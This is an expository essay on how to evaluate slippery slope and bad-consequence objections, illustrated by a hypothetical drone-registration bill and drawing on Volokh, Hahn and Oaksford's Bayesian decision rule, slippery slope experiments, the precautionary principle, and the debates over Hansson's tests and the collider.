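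**Equality.** In another of his examples, a state offers vouchers for private schools but excludes religious ones. Some voters would prefer no vouchers at all, but think it unfair to give them to everyone except religious families, so they vote to include religious schools. Judges can also extend a policy. If a state legalizes marijuana sales but clearly forbids advertising, a court may still strike down the advertising ban, because US free speech law makes it much harder to ban advertisements for a legal product.

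**Changed attitudes.** People sometimes take a practice's legality as evidence that it is right. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that the police need no warrant to record the numbers a person dials. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use in 2001, Volokh recalls, both sides argued over how closely it resembled the telephone case, and few people asked whether the telephone ruling had been right. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total gun ban, described an assault weapons ban as a purely symbolic step whose real use was to get the public accustomed to regulation.

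*Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* (Volokh, 2005) argues that the inference can be reasonable, since someone who has never studied a question may do well to defer to institutions that usually get things right. But there is little evidence that laws change minds. Support for abortion rights rose by 6 percent from 1972 to 1973, the year the Supreme Court recognized the right in *Roe v. Wade*, but it had already been rising by about 3 percent a year, and it then leveled off. One study Volokh cites found that some Supreme Court rulings moved opinion toward the Court's position, some moved it away and some had no effect.

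**Tolerance of small changes.** Most people have no time to fight every minor rule, and those who do fight look petty or extreme. A series of small rules can therefore add up to something that people would have resisted if it had been proposed all at once. The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog on which Volokh reprinted his article in 2022, also describes a finding that adding a new option can make people relatively more likely to choose the one that is now in the middle. Researchers have replicated this with mock juries. If voters behave the same way, each modest law makes a formerly extreme proposal look more moderate.

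A law can change how much political power the opponents of the next law have. If gun registration is enough of a nuisance that fewer people buy guns, gun owners become a smaller voting bloc, and confiscation meets less resistance. The critic of drone paperwork could make the same argument, since fewer hobbyists would mean fewer opponents of a ban.

**Political momentum.** Legislators who are unsure which side is stronger tend to go along with whichever side won last. A 1993 *New York Times* editorial on gun control said that "the details of the legislation are less important than the momentum." Volokh thinks this was sound advice for supporters of gun control, and that opponents could reasonably act on it too, by fighting a mild bill just to deny the other side a win. He adds that court victories create much less momentum, because they tell legislators little about how many votes a movement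 controls.

Volokh counts six routes from gun registration to confiscation. Two make confiscation easier, through cheaper searches and easier warrants. The other four involve changed attitudes, small changes, political power and momentum. He finds only the first two fairly plausible. He therefore sets aside, at least for this case, the popular story in which people gradually get used to gun control, even though he has done more than any other scholar to defend slippery slope arguments. He notes that confiscation did follow registration in England, New York City and Australia, but says it is impossible to be sure that registration helped cause it. A drone critic following his example would drop most of the routes and defend the one about the cheap list of names.

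### Reasons that carry over

Volokh focuses on what changes around the later decision, while Rizzo and Whitman focus more on the reasons people give for each decision, since a reason accepted once can be used again. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* they describe layers of justification, in which people justify a decision by a rule, a rule by a theory of the rule's purpose, and a theory by the broad assumptions of their profession or community.

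They illustrate the layers with a student who misses an exam and asks for another. The professor refuses because the rule requires a doctor's note. The student replies that the rule exists to excuse people with good reasons, and that a great-aunt's death is a good reason. If the professor accepts this argument, the student gets the exam, but the professor has also accepted a theory of the rule, which the next student can appeal to with a different good reason. To predict what will happen, a critic has to know which theory the professor has accepted, not just that there has been one exception.

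The mechanism can also work through costs. Rizzo and Whitman imagine a country that adopts publicly funded health care. Taxpayers now pay for the results of other people's bad habits, so voters who used to see regulating diets as meddling have a financial reason to support it, even though their values have not changed.

In a third version, judges make exceptions out of sympathy. A judge who cares about both mercy and a reputation for following precedent may hesitate to excuse a poor defendant from a contract. After a few unusually compassionate colleagues have done it, the same ruling looks less like a departure from precedent, and the hesitant judge does the same. Each exception makes the next one easier, so contracts may end up weaker than almost any of the judges wanted. Courts can also drift by treating each new case like the one before it, until the latest case does not resemble the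 first (psychologists have looked for a similar drift in how people apply ordinary categories).

A skeptic may ask what is wrong with any of this. If voters come to favor Z because they have accepted good reasons for it, perhaps they have learned something. Rizzo and Whitman reply that people can object to the circumstances in which Z will look attractive, and can judge today that it would be bad to acquire certain values. This works for the health care example, where costs do the pushing. It is weaker against changed attitudes, because every generation could use it to protect its own prejudices. Volokh's answer seems better to me​

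## The view that an objection is as strong as its probability and its badness

Volokh's mechanisms explain how passing one law can make a later one more likely, but not how much weight a legislator should give that when voting. Even if a drone register would certainly raise the chance of a ban, the objection is weak if the chance rises very little or a ban would do little harm. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, psychologists then at Cardiff University and Birkbeck College London, proposed estimating both factors and combining them.

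*A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (2006) takes three fallacies from the textbook list, including the slippery slope, and matches each with widely accepted arguments that have the same structure. The fault in the bad arguments must therefore lie in their content. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (2006) gives pairs of examples that differ in only one respect. The claim that legalizing cocaine will increase heroin use seems stronger than the same claim about cannabis, because the outcome seems likelier. The objection that legal cannabis will lead more people to take heroin seems stronger than the objection that it will lead more people to listen to reggae, even if both outcomes are equally likely, because hardly anyone minds reggae. The paper's example of a bad slippery slope argument is that banning automatic weapons would be the first step toward a communist state.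 On its account, the argument is weak because the outcome is so improbable, however many steps lead to it. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007) extends this into a general theory, on which arguments of the same form can differ in strength because their content differs.

On this theory, which is Bayesian, a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the person revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Suppose a neighboring state set up a drone register and then banned drones, and that this was three times as likely if registers make legislators readier to pass bans as if they don't. A skeptic who gave that effect a probability of 0.1 (odds of 1 to 9) should multiply the odds by three and raise the probability to 0.25. A critic who gave it 0.5 should raise it to 0.75. They still disagree about the probability, but they can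 agree on how strongly the evidence supports the effect.

### The decision rule

An objection from consequences is about what to do, so probability alone isn't enough to judge it. Hahn and Oaksford therefore add decision theory. For each option, a person multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total.

With one proposal and one feared outcome, the calculation is short. Let *b* be the net benefit of A with Z left out, *c* the badness of Z, *p* the probability of Z if the legislature adopts A, and *q* the probability of Z if it does not. Adopting A is worth *b* − *pc*, and rejecting it is worth −*qc*. Rejecting is the better choice when −*qc* is greater than *b* − *pc*, which rearranges to:

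(*p* − *q*) × *c* > *b*

The objection succeeds when the added risk times the badness of Z exceeds the net benefit of A.

The psychologists say less about *q*. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, describe the probability side of such an argument as the chance of the outcome given the proposal. On that account, if sunsets were bad enough, the fact that the sun will set after drone registration is introduced would be a strong objection to registration, even though the sun would set anyway. Calculating the value of both adopting and rejecting the proposal brings in the baseline.

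Under this rule, unlike in the textbooks, an objection can have a long chain and still count, though a long chain usually makes *p* small. An objection with a small *p* can count too. Corner and colleagues point out that it can be rational to avoid an action with an improbable outcome if the outcome is catastrophic enough. The added risk can also be negative. For example, if registration lets the police catch the few reckless flyers, the public may lose interest in a ban, and the critic's fear of a ban then becomes a reason to vote for the bill.

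### Multiplying the links

When Z lies at the end of a chain, the probability of reaching it that way is the product of the probabilities of the links. Five links at 0.8 give about 0.33, as in the earlier example, and ten give about 0.11. Each link's probability must be conditional on all the earlier links having held. If a legislature has a 5 percent chance of seriously debating a ban and a 3 percent chance of passing one, the chance that it does both is 3 percent, because it can't pass a ban that it hasn't debated. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.03 would give 0.15 percent, which is twenty times too low.

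A chain of events is no more probable than its least probable step, because the whole chain can't happen without that step. So even a critic who gives only rough figures contradicts himself if he puts the chance of a drone ban at 2 percent and the chance of a police state at 5 percent, but thinks a police state could only come after such a ban.

Walton prefers a different rule for chains, named after Theophrastus, under which the conclusion is at least as strong as the weakest link. Under it, a chain of ten links at 0.8 would still support its conclusion to at least 0.8. This can't be right for predictions. The chance of heads on each toss of a coin is 0.5, but the chance of ten heads in a row is about one in a thousand. Walton could reply that he means plausibility, not probability, and his rule is a reasonable way to ask whether each step of a story makes sense. But a legislator weighing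 Z against the benefits of a bill needs to know how likely the whole story is.

Separate routes to Z, by contrast, raise its probability. Suppose a register gives a 3 percent chance of a ban by making searches cheaper and a 2 percent chance by making warrants easier to get. The chance of a ban by at least one of these routes is at most 5 percent, and a little lower if both could happen together. A supporter who finds the weak step in one route has refuted that route, but to refute the prediction they also have to deal with any other routes, at least those that somebody has described.

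### The drone ban in numbers

Here is the ban objection with invented probabilities for three links:

- **0.6:** enough owners register for the list to make a ban cheap to enforce.
- **0.3:** if so, a later legislature seriously considers a ban.
- **0.2:** if it does, it passes one.

The product is 0.036. If a ban could follow the bill only in this way, the chance of a ban once the bill passes is 0.036. Without the bill, the chance is 0.01, perhaps because a bad accident could lead the legislature to create a register and a ban together. The bill therefore adds 0.026 to the chance of a ban.

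Now suppose that the bill's benefit, after subtracting the fee and the paperwork, is 5 units. The units serve only to compare outcomes. If a ban would do 100 units of harm, the expected added harm is 2.6 units, which is less than the benefit, so the objection fails. If a ban would do 400 units of harm, the expected added harm is 10.4 units, and the objection succeeds. The expected added harm equals the benefit when a ban would do about 192 units of harm, so a legislator who accepts the probabilities only has to decide whether a ban would be more than about 38 times as bad as the bill is good.

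Whether the objection succeeds also depends on the probabilities. The table shows the expected added harm as the probability of the last link changes and everything else stays the same. The objection succeeds wherever that harm is above 5.

| Chance that a legislature considering a ban passes it | If a ban costs 100 units | If a ban costs 400 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
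| 0.4 | 6.2 | 24.8 |

The baseline can matter just as much. If the chance of a ban without the bill were 0.03 instead of 0.01, the added risk would fall to 0.006, and the objection would fail even if a ban were as bad as 400 units, because the expected loss would be only 2.4 units. A critic who talks only about how terrible a ban would be and a sponsor who talks only about how unlikely it is may both overlook the baseline, even though it can decide whether the objection succeeds.

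The benefit of 5 units is also a prediction, since it depends on the chance that the register will help the police trace a stray drone before it causes an accident. A sponsor who exaggerates that chance distorts the calculation as much as a critic who exaggerates the chance of a ban.

### Do people judge arguments this way?

Whether people ought to follow the rule is a separate question from whether they do, and the experiments are mostly evidence about the second. Stancu distinguishes strict Bayesians, who start from the rule and then turn to behavior, from soft Bayesians, who start from how people reason and find it broadly compatible with the rule.

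In the first experiment, Corner and colleagues gave 60 psychology students at Cardiff four short scenarios each, on voluntary euthanasia, identity cards, newspaper deliveries to a small shop, and postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs. Each scenario ended with a slippery slope argument, which the students rated from 0 (unconvincing) to 10 (very convincing). The researchers varied how likely and how bad the outcome was. In the euthanasia scenario, the worse outcome was "medical murder". To make it seem likely, one version had the British Medical Association warn that clear guidelines would be hard to write. To make it seem unlikely, another had the association promise strict guidelines and say that doctors who broke them would lose their registration. In the milder versions, the outcome was that other patients would come to feel their lives were less worthwhile.

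Arguments with a likely outcome scored about a point higher than arguments with an unlikely one, and arguments with a very bad outcome scored about a point higher than those with a milder one. Adam Corner repeated the experiment three times for his doctorate under Hahn, changing some of the topics. Corner (2008), in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, reports these average ratings:

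| Participants | Likely outcome | Unlikely outcome | Very bad outcome | Less bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 undergraduates | 5.8 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| 80 undergraduates | 5.05 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| 97 sixth-form students | 6.05 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

This is good evidence that people don't treat all slippery slope arguments as equally bad, and that probability and badness both affect their judgment, but not that they multiply the two. If they did, a change in probability would make more difference when the outcome is worse. Going from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 40 units of expected harm if Z does 100 units of harm, but only 4 if it does 10. Corner looked for this pattern and did not find it in the combined results from all 313 participants. Among the sixth-form students, there was a statistically significant interaction between probability and badness, but in the opposite direction. Probability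 made a difference of about 1.5 points when the outcome was less bad and only about 0.7 when it was very bad. People may add probability and badness. Or they may multiply them, but use the rating scale so that each doubling of the expected harm raises the rating by the same number of points, which would look like adding. We can't tell from ratings of this kind which they do.

Corner also tested whether the arguments changed minds. He asked 80 students how much they favored voluntary identity cards, gave them some unrelated tasks, had them read one of two arguments against the cards, and then asked again. In the strong version, a government adviser said that a compulsory scheme, with a £1,000 fine for not carrying a card, would be hard to stop. In the weak version, the compulsory scheme was milder and the House of Lords opposed it. Support fell by 1.25 points on an 11-point scale after the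 strong argument and by 0.25 after the weak one. The two groups' final ratings did not differ significantly, so the evidence that the strong argument was more persuasive rests on how much the ratings changed.

Corner takes the results as a reply to Enoch's case against using slippery slope arguments at all. The results do show that people can tell good ones from bad ones when somebody tells them which outcomes are likely, as a medical association or a panel of experts usually did in these scenarios. But legislators have to work out the likelihood themselves, often while experts on both sides give them opposite answers. The scenarios also left out how likely the outcome was without the proposal, so the experiments don't show whether people think about added risk at all.

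### Why similar cases slide together

Corner and colleagues also wanted to know whether people have good reason to expect a slide, so they looked at how people sort things into categories. Most everyday categories have no sharp boundary, and people judge a new case partly by how close it is to cases they have already classified. Accepting one borderline case into a category can therefore make people more likely to accept the next.

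To test this, they invented a rule under which the Finnish government protects an area from building if it has an "unusually high number" of large animal species. The government had refused to protect areas with 114 and 149 species and had protected areas with 224 and 259. Two groups of 15 students then decided whether an area with 179 qualified. In the group told that the government had also protected an area with 194 species, 11 students said that the area with 179 qualified. In the group told that the government had also protected an area with 218, none did. This makes sense, because 179 is closer to 194 than to 149, but closer to 149 than to 218.

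Another 30 students read a housing association's argument that protecting the middle area would lead to protection for the area with 179 species too. They rated it 4 out of 10 when the middle area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. They found the argument more convincing in the case where other students did slide, but even then they rated it below the middle of the scale.

In a follow-up in Corner's thesis, the same 40 students made the decision twice, first after learning about the area with 218 species and again after learning about the area with 194. Significantly more of them said yes the second time, when half did. A group can slide without anyone in it changing their mind, as in Volokh's voting example, but here individuals moved the boundary themselves.

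Numbers of species are unusually easy to compare, so Corner also tested arguments about crimes. He told 52 students about an island where every crime would carry either less than 20 years in prison or at least 20. The islanders had put burglary and arson in the lighter category, and manslaughter, rape and murder in the heavier one. The argument was that if they put one kind of assault in the lighter category, assault with a gun would follow. Students rated the argument at 5.02 when the first crime was assault with a knife and 2.66 when it was assault without a weapon. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, confirmed the general finding that people expect slippage when the start and end of the slope seem to belong to the same category. They also found that the relation between people's confidence in their sorting judgments and how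 strong they rated the arguments depended on how similar the two ends were.

This mechanism is most convincing when judges, planning officials or others have to apply a vague rule case by case. If the Finnish rule had required at least 190 species, the area with 179 would have failed, whatever the government had done about its neighbors. That supports the reply that laws can draw clear lines. The mechanism also suggests which predictions about drones to take seriously. Requiring owners to register is quite like requiring them to pass a test, since both are conditions for flying, so a legislature that has accepted one may easily accept the other. A ban isn't a condition for flying, so a critic who fears one has to rely on the cheap list of names, or on some other argument that doesn't depend on the two policies seeming alike.

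### Where the numbers come from

People who apply the decision rule to a real bill will face the objection that the numbers are made up. For example, too few states have registered drones for anyone to estimate from their records how often a ban followed. Walton has argued that putting numbers on the premises of everyday arguments is often impossible or unhelpful.

Hahn and Oaksford reply that a Bayesian probability doesn't need such a record, because it measures how strongly somebody believes something. People have such beliefs about single events all the time, such as whether Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy. The probabilities a person gives must also be consistent with one another. In Hahn and Oaksford's example, one of two men hit the other in a fight. Someone who gives a probability of 0.6 that the first man did it and 0.5 that the second did should be willing to pay $6 for a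 ticket worth $10 if it was the first man, and $5 for a ticket worth $10 if it was the second. That person will spend $11 and get back $10 whichever man did it.

The reply rebuts the claim that such numbers are meaningless, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. A critic can consistently believe that drone registration has a 90% chance of leading to a police state. Hahn and Oaksford also point out that people who start with different probabilities will come to agree if they see enough evidence, unless one of them started at exactly 0 or 1. But Hahn and Oaksford accept that everyday disputes often lack that much evidence. Much of the evidence about a new law arrives only after the vote.

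Some evidence suggests that the starting probabilities differ with politics. Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, asked 251 Americans how likely certain chains of events were, such as one in which lowering the drinking age leads to children driving at ten. The more conservative participants gave higher probabilities, although the researchers had avoided politicized topics such as abortion. The correlation was small (0.16). The researchers also looked for it in samples from the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. Legislators from opposite ends of this political scale may therefore get different answers from the decision rule even if they agree about everything else.

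A related complaint is that a figure such as 0.026 is falsely precise, because it looks like a measurement but came from three guesses. Hahn and Oaksford reply that people can use a number without claiming that every digit is right. People can choose from just five values, from 0.1 for "very unlikely" to 0.9 for "almost certain", or give a range. They can also try different values and see whether the conclusion changes, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis.

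The five-point scale isn't much use for far-fetched outcomes, because it can't distinguish a chance of one in ten from a chance of one in a million. Ranges show the uncertainty better, but they widen quickly in a chain. Suppose the three drone links lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.4, and between 0.1 and 0.3. None of these ranges looks unreasonable, but the product could be anything from 0.01 to 0.084. With a baseline of 0.01, the added risk could be zero or more than 7 percent, so the objection could fail or succeed whether a ban costs 100 units or 400. The legislators still have to vote, but sensitivity analysis shows them that their guesses don't settle the matter, and which guesses it would be most useful to improve.

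Walton has a deeper objection to using probability. In an assault trial, a small man can say it is implausible that he would attack a much bigger one, and the big man can say it is implausible that he would attack a small man in front of witnesses. Walton concludes that a claim and its opposite can both be plausible, whereas their probabilities must add to 1. Hahn and Oaksford answer that this is just conflicting evidence, which a court has to weigh before it reaches a verdict. They are right about the verdict, but plausibility is still useful earlier. A register could plausibly lead to a ban by making a ban cheap, or prevent one by making flyers accountable. Both ideas belong in the debate before anyone tries to judge which effect is larger.

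### Disagreement about how bad Z is

People also disagree about badness, and evidence may not settle that disagreement. A devoted hobbyist might rate the badness of a ban at 400 units, and somebody who flies twice a year might rate it at 20. People who hate the noise of drones would welcome a ban, so for them the prediction is a reason to support the bill. All of them can be rational according to decision theory. Each person can use it to work out what follows from their own values, but the legislature can't use it to decide whose values to use.

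The rule still helps people see what they disagree about. If the hobbyist and the sponsor both accept an added risk of about 0.026, they can stop arguing about whether a ban is coming and argue about how much it would matter.

Some critics will refuse to trade Z off against benefits, treating it as one of Fairclough's critical objections. Under the rule, this amounts to giving Z infinite badness, so that any added risk of it, however small, outweighs any benefit. But if the alternatives also carry some risk of Z, they are infinitely bad too, and the rule can't be used to choose between them and the proposal.

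What people want to do may also affect how bad they judge an outcome to be. In another of Corner's experiments, participants read warnings that urged them to make a sacrifice to prevent something bad. They rated the outcome as slightly less bad when preventing it required a big sacrifice, though according to decision theory the size of the sacrifice should make no difference. Corner suggests that they were making themselves more comfortable about not acting. The difference was only about a third of a point, but a similar effect may occur in real debates. A sponsor who has worked on a bill for two years may sincerely think that a ban wouldn't be so terrible, partly because taking the danger seriously would mean giving up the bill.

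### When Z is supposed to happen

The claim "Registration will lead to a ban" doesn't say when the ban will come. Davide Liga and Monica Palmirani, who study how software could extract arguments from ordinary language, treat this as a distinct type of uncertainty. Their paper *Uncertainty in Argumentation Schemes* (2020) marks each premise and question in Walton's schemes for arguments from bad consequences and slippery slopes with the kinds of uncertainty it contains. They add a label for time, which words such as "will", "would" and "future" signal. They warn that some critical questions about a slope, such as whether the person on it will lose control, may have no answer except an arbitrary prediction, so they rephrase these questions to ask what signs there are that it may happen. This is a sensible change, because a critic can produce signs today, such as a draft bill or a party's promise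 to ban drones.

The missing date also affects the probability. Suppose that once a register exists, the state has a 0.5 percent chance of banning drones each year. The chance of a ban is then about 5 percent within ten years, 22 percent within fifty, and 39 percent within a century. A critic who says "eventually" can make almost any outcome look probable by choosing a long enough period. But the baseline also rises over time, as do the register's benefits if it prevents a few accidents every year. A fair comparison has to use the same period for all three.

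Giving a period also lets others check the forecast. If a critic says a ban is likely within ten years and none comes in that time, that counts against the reasoning behind the forecast, though a single case would count for little if the critic had put the chance at only 5 percent. A critic who gives no period can always say the ban is still coming. But for some feared outcomes, people may be unable to give even a rough probability for any period, and defenders of precaution think the decision rule is the wrong tool for those.

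## The view that a plausible disaster is enough when the stakes are high

A legislator who can't put even a rough probability on a disaster can't use the decision rule, but still has to vote. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a rule for such cases in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). When people disagree about what a powerful new technology will do, he argued, they should give the bad forecast priority over the good one, because acting on a mistaken good forecast could do far more harm than acting on a mistaken bad one. He did not think that bad forecasts were more likely to come true.

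Jonas gave several reasons. Evolution proceeds by small steps, so its mistakes are survivable, whereas modern technology proceeds by steps so large that one mistake may leave nobody to learn from it. Technology also gathers momentum, so people who freely take the first step may have little choice about later ones. This is itself a slippery slope argument. Finally, nobody owns the future of humanity, so nobody is entitled to gamble with it. Jonas would let a leader stake everything to escape a greater evil, but not to make a tolerable life better. *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, a review in the *Claremont Review of Books*, interprets this as a check on the belief that people must improve the human lot at all costs. Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear" because people often discover what they value by imagining its loss.

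The philosopher Nicholas Shackel made a similar argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that a few people feared would make a black hole and destroy the earth. After a physicist called the idea ridiculous, Shackel replied in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on* that showing a disaster to be very unlikely is not enough to dismiss it. He wrote that nobody is at liberty to risk all present and future goodness, even though physicists may have the power to do so.

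### Why its holders will not wait for a probability

Most evidence about ordinary risks comes from past harm. Insurers know how often houses burn down because many have, but a disaster that can happen only once leaves no such record in advance. In 1991, when scientists were less sure than they are now that people were warming the climate, a diplomat speaking for small island states said that they could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the remark in support of a legal duty to regulate artificial intelligence.

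Experts sometimes offer a probability, but it may be less reliable than it looks. According to *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), a blog post on the collider dispute, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that most such estimates assume known physics, which is what the experiment is meant to test. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. The overall chance is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts are wrong. These numbers are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could get better ones.

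The two ways of being wrong also differ in whether they can be reversed. A government that holds back a harmless technology can change its mind later and lose only some years of benefit, but it can't undo a decision to permit a technology that destroys something irreplaceable. This is probably the best argument for precaution, but it assumes that governments do change their minds. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), describes a case where many did not. In the early 1980s, countries all over the world imposed a lifetime ban on blood donations from men who have sex with men, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests have since made a lifetime ban pointless, but many countries still had one in 2020. The ban makes donors scarcer and may encourage prejudice.

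### A weak wording and a strong one

Governments have adopted this idea as the precautionary principle, but its versions differ widely in what they require. Under the best-known weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes an excuse for inaction but doesn't specify which measures to take.

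The UN General Assembly adopted a strong version of this view in the 1982 World Charter for Nature. Under the charter, an activity "should not proceed" if people do not fully understand the harm it might do. This shifts the burden of proof from the critic to the proposer, who has to show that the activity is safe.

Druzin and colleagues explain the reasoning for reversing the burden of proof, so that the party threatening harm must show that its actions are safe. Christopher Weeramantry, a judge on the International Court of Justice, argued in 1995 that this party may hold most of the information about the harm. A 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic applied the idea to states that wanted to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste at sea, requiring them to report studies showing that dumping would not endanger people or marine life. In 2010, however, the court declined to interpret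 the precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues favor the reversal for companies that develop AI, but admit that it does not yet have enough international support.

In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea took a position between the two wordings, finding that states must take precautions when the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks." This standard requires more than a bare possibility but less than a probability, and it fits the view in this section best.

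In the dispute over the drone bill, the burden of proof depends on who counts as the proposer. The sponsors would have to prove that a list of names will never help a tyrant if registration is the hazardous activity, and the hobbyists would have to prove that no drone will ever hit an airliner if flying is. Neither proof is possible. Weeramantry's reason, if it applies at all, puts the burden on the hobbyists, because they know how they fly, while the sponsors know no more than anyone else about future tyrants.

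### Hansson's tests for bare possibilities

The strong wording does not distinguish serious possibilities from idle ones. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, took up this problem during the debate over nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Critics warned of self-replicating machines and of brain implants that control behavior. Nobody knew whether such devices could ever work or could estimate their probability.

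Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that rests only on such a possibility. In the negative form, A can lead to B, and B should not happen, so people should not do A. In the positive form, A can lead to something good, so people should do A. Nanotechnology enthusiasts used the positive form when they promised cheap solar energy and cures for major diseases. Hansson noticed that enthusiasts and opponents each saw the uncertainty in the other side's predictions but played it down in their own.

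Some of these arguments are good. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him not to, because it might be loaded. There is no reason to think that it is, but he ought to listen. The warning is persuasive because he gains almost nothing by pulling the trigger, so under the decision rule a tiny added risk is enough reason not to. Suppose somebody instead argued that nobody should research tiny drug-carrying devices because they might turn out to be toxic after years of use. That would be much less persuasive, since the devices might also cure people better than existing treatments do.

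People can invent mere possibility arguments without limit, so a debate that considers only those someone has mentioned will favor the side with more passionate people to think them up. Hansson proposes two tests.

The test of **alternative effects** is whether A could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Critics of nanotechnology feared that armies would attack with insect-sized flying robots. But armies could also use the robots for spying, and if each side can see what the other is doing, war may become less likely. The critic can answer that terrorists might use the robots too, and the defender can reply that spying robots would leave terrorists fewer places to hide. Hansson doesn't say who wins this exchange, but he thinks the test is useful because it makes both sides examine their assumptions.

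The test for alternative causes is whether B is just as plausible without A. Some critics said that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. The same is true of almost any useful invention, including those that would be funded instead. The test also applies to enthusiasts' arguments. Cheap desalination was a popular reason to fund nanotechnology, but nobody knew whether nanotechnology or something else, such as biotechnology, would provide it.

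The police-state objection to the drone bill fails both tests. The "no brink" reply from competitive debate is that one more list would make little difference to a tyrant, so a police state is about as plausible without the bill as with it. The bill might also prevent a police state, because an attack with an untraceable drone could frighten the public into accepting emergency powers, and this story is about as plausible as the critic's. The risk of a police state is therefore no reason to reject the bill, though this doesn't show that the bill is good.

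The objection that registration could lead to a ban does better on these tests. A cheap list of drone owners exists only if somebody makes one, so the danger is fairly specific to registration. But registration could also calm the public and make a ban less likely, and without evidence from elsewhere it is hard to say which is more plausible. The same tests apply to the sponsors' warning about an airliner. Software that keeps drones away from airports might prevent a collision without a register, and the most reckless flyers may not register.

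One weakness of the tests is that both sides have to agree on what is "no less plausible." A critic determined to keep a fear alive can always call the rival story far-fetched. Hansson's later article shows how science can help. Some activists still say that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. Nobody can rule this out with complete certainty, but studies have found that autism is no more common among vaccinated people, and nobody has offered a plausible mechanism. So there is no more reason to think that the vaccine causes autism than that it protects against it, or that merry-go-rounds cause it.

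### From "if" to "then"

A remote possibility can come to seem like a fact just because people keep discussing it. Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, calls this the "if and then" syndrome. A speaker begins with a technology that might conceivably arrive and moves on to a consequence that needs attention now, and the audience stops asking whether the technology will arrive.

Nordmann, a philosopher in Darmstadt, uses research on aging to show how people lose sight of the "if" in a conditional claim. If people could ever conquer aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. But this easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. He contrasts this with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continue. That warning kept people's attention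 on the "if", because it led them to ask whether the trends would continue and how to stop them.

He mainly objects that such arguments present remote possibilities as foresight and use up ethical concern, which he considers scarce, on futures that may never come while current developments go unexamined. He criticizes enthusiasts and alarmists alike. A drone critic would follow the same pattern by moving from "if a tyrant ever took power here, the register would tell his police whom to visit" to "so a vote for the register is a vote for the secret police."

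Rebecca Roache, another philosopher, replied in 2008. King, Whitaker and Jones summarize her argument in *Speculative Ethics* (2011) before answering it. Roache says that some remote possibilities would be very good or very bad, and that people have to think about them early to steer toward the good ones and away from the bad ones. Otherwise, ethicists can only deal with problems that have already arrived. An unlikely outcome can also deserve attention. If a child is trapped in a cave, most people would be horrified by the suggestion that rescuers should stay home because they will probably not find the child alive. Roache's other examples are the lawsuit to stop the collider and the danger that bacteria will become resistant to every antibiotic.

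King and colleagues answer that the lawsuit shows only that the people who brought it took the danger seriously. Physicists had a good reason not to, because particles from space with the same or higher energies hit the earth all the time, as Hansson mentions in a note. King and colleagues then change the cave example so that several children are lost in several caves and there are too few rescuers. In that case, it would be reasonable to start where the chances are best. Resistant infections were already a serious problem during the influenza pandemic of 1957 and 1958, so the antibiotics example isn't really about a remote future.

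The two sides are fairly close. Roache agrees that some possibilities are too unlikely to be worth the time, and King and colleagues agree that an improbable outcome can deserve attention if enough depends on it. King and colleagues also object that Roache would have to evaluate every imaginable future to find the important ones. This seems too strong, because Roache could quickly dismiss many of them with tests like Hansson's.

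One of Nordmann's own examples gives Roache some support. It is a proposal to adjust criminal law to hold machines responsible if they come to act more and more on their own. Such machines looked remote in 2007. Less than twenty years later, companies run AI agents that work for hours without supervision, and who answers for what they do is a practical question.

### The objection that precaution forbids everything

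In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong wording. He argued that the principle threatens to be "paralyzing", because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. Every option carries some risk, so if any risk is enough to rule out an option, none is left. Under the strong wording, the legislature can neither pass the drone bill, because it might help a tyrant, nor reject it, because an unregistered drone might bring down an airliner.

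The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the same point as a joke in *Better safe than sorry*. He demanded that physicists switch on the collider as soon as possible, because nobody could exclude the possibility that aliens would arrive the next year, find that humans had not yet produced a Higgs boson, and enslave them for being so primitive. In the comments, he explained that the collider's critics were assuming, without evidence, that switching it on was riskier than leaving it off. The economist Robin Hanson couldn't believe that Aaronson really doubted this. Aaronson agreed that switching it on carried a greater risk of immediate destruction, but he had no idea which choice made civilization more likely to end by 2100. So the comparison depends on the period, as it does with a drone ban.

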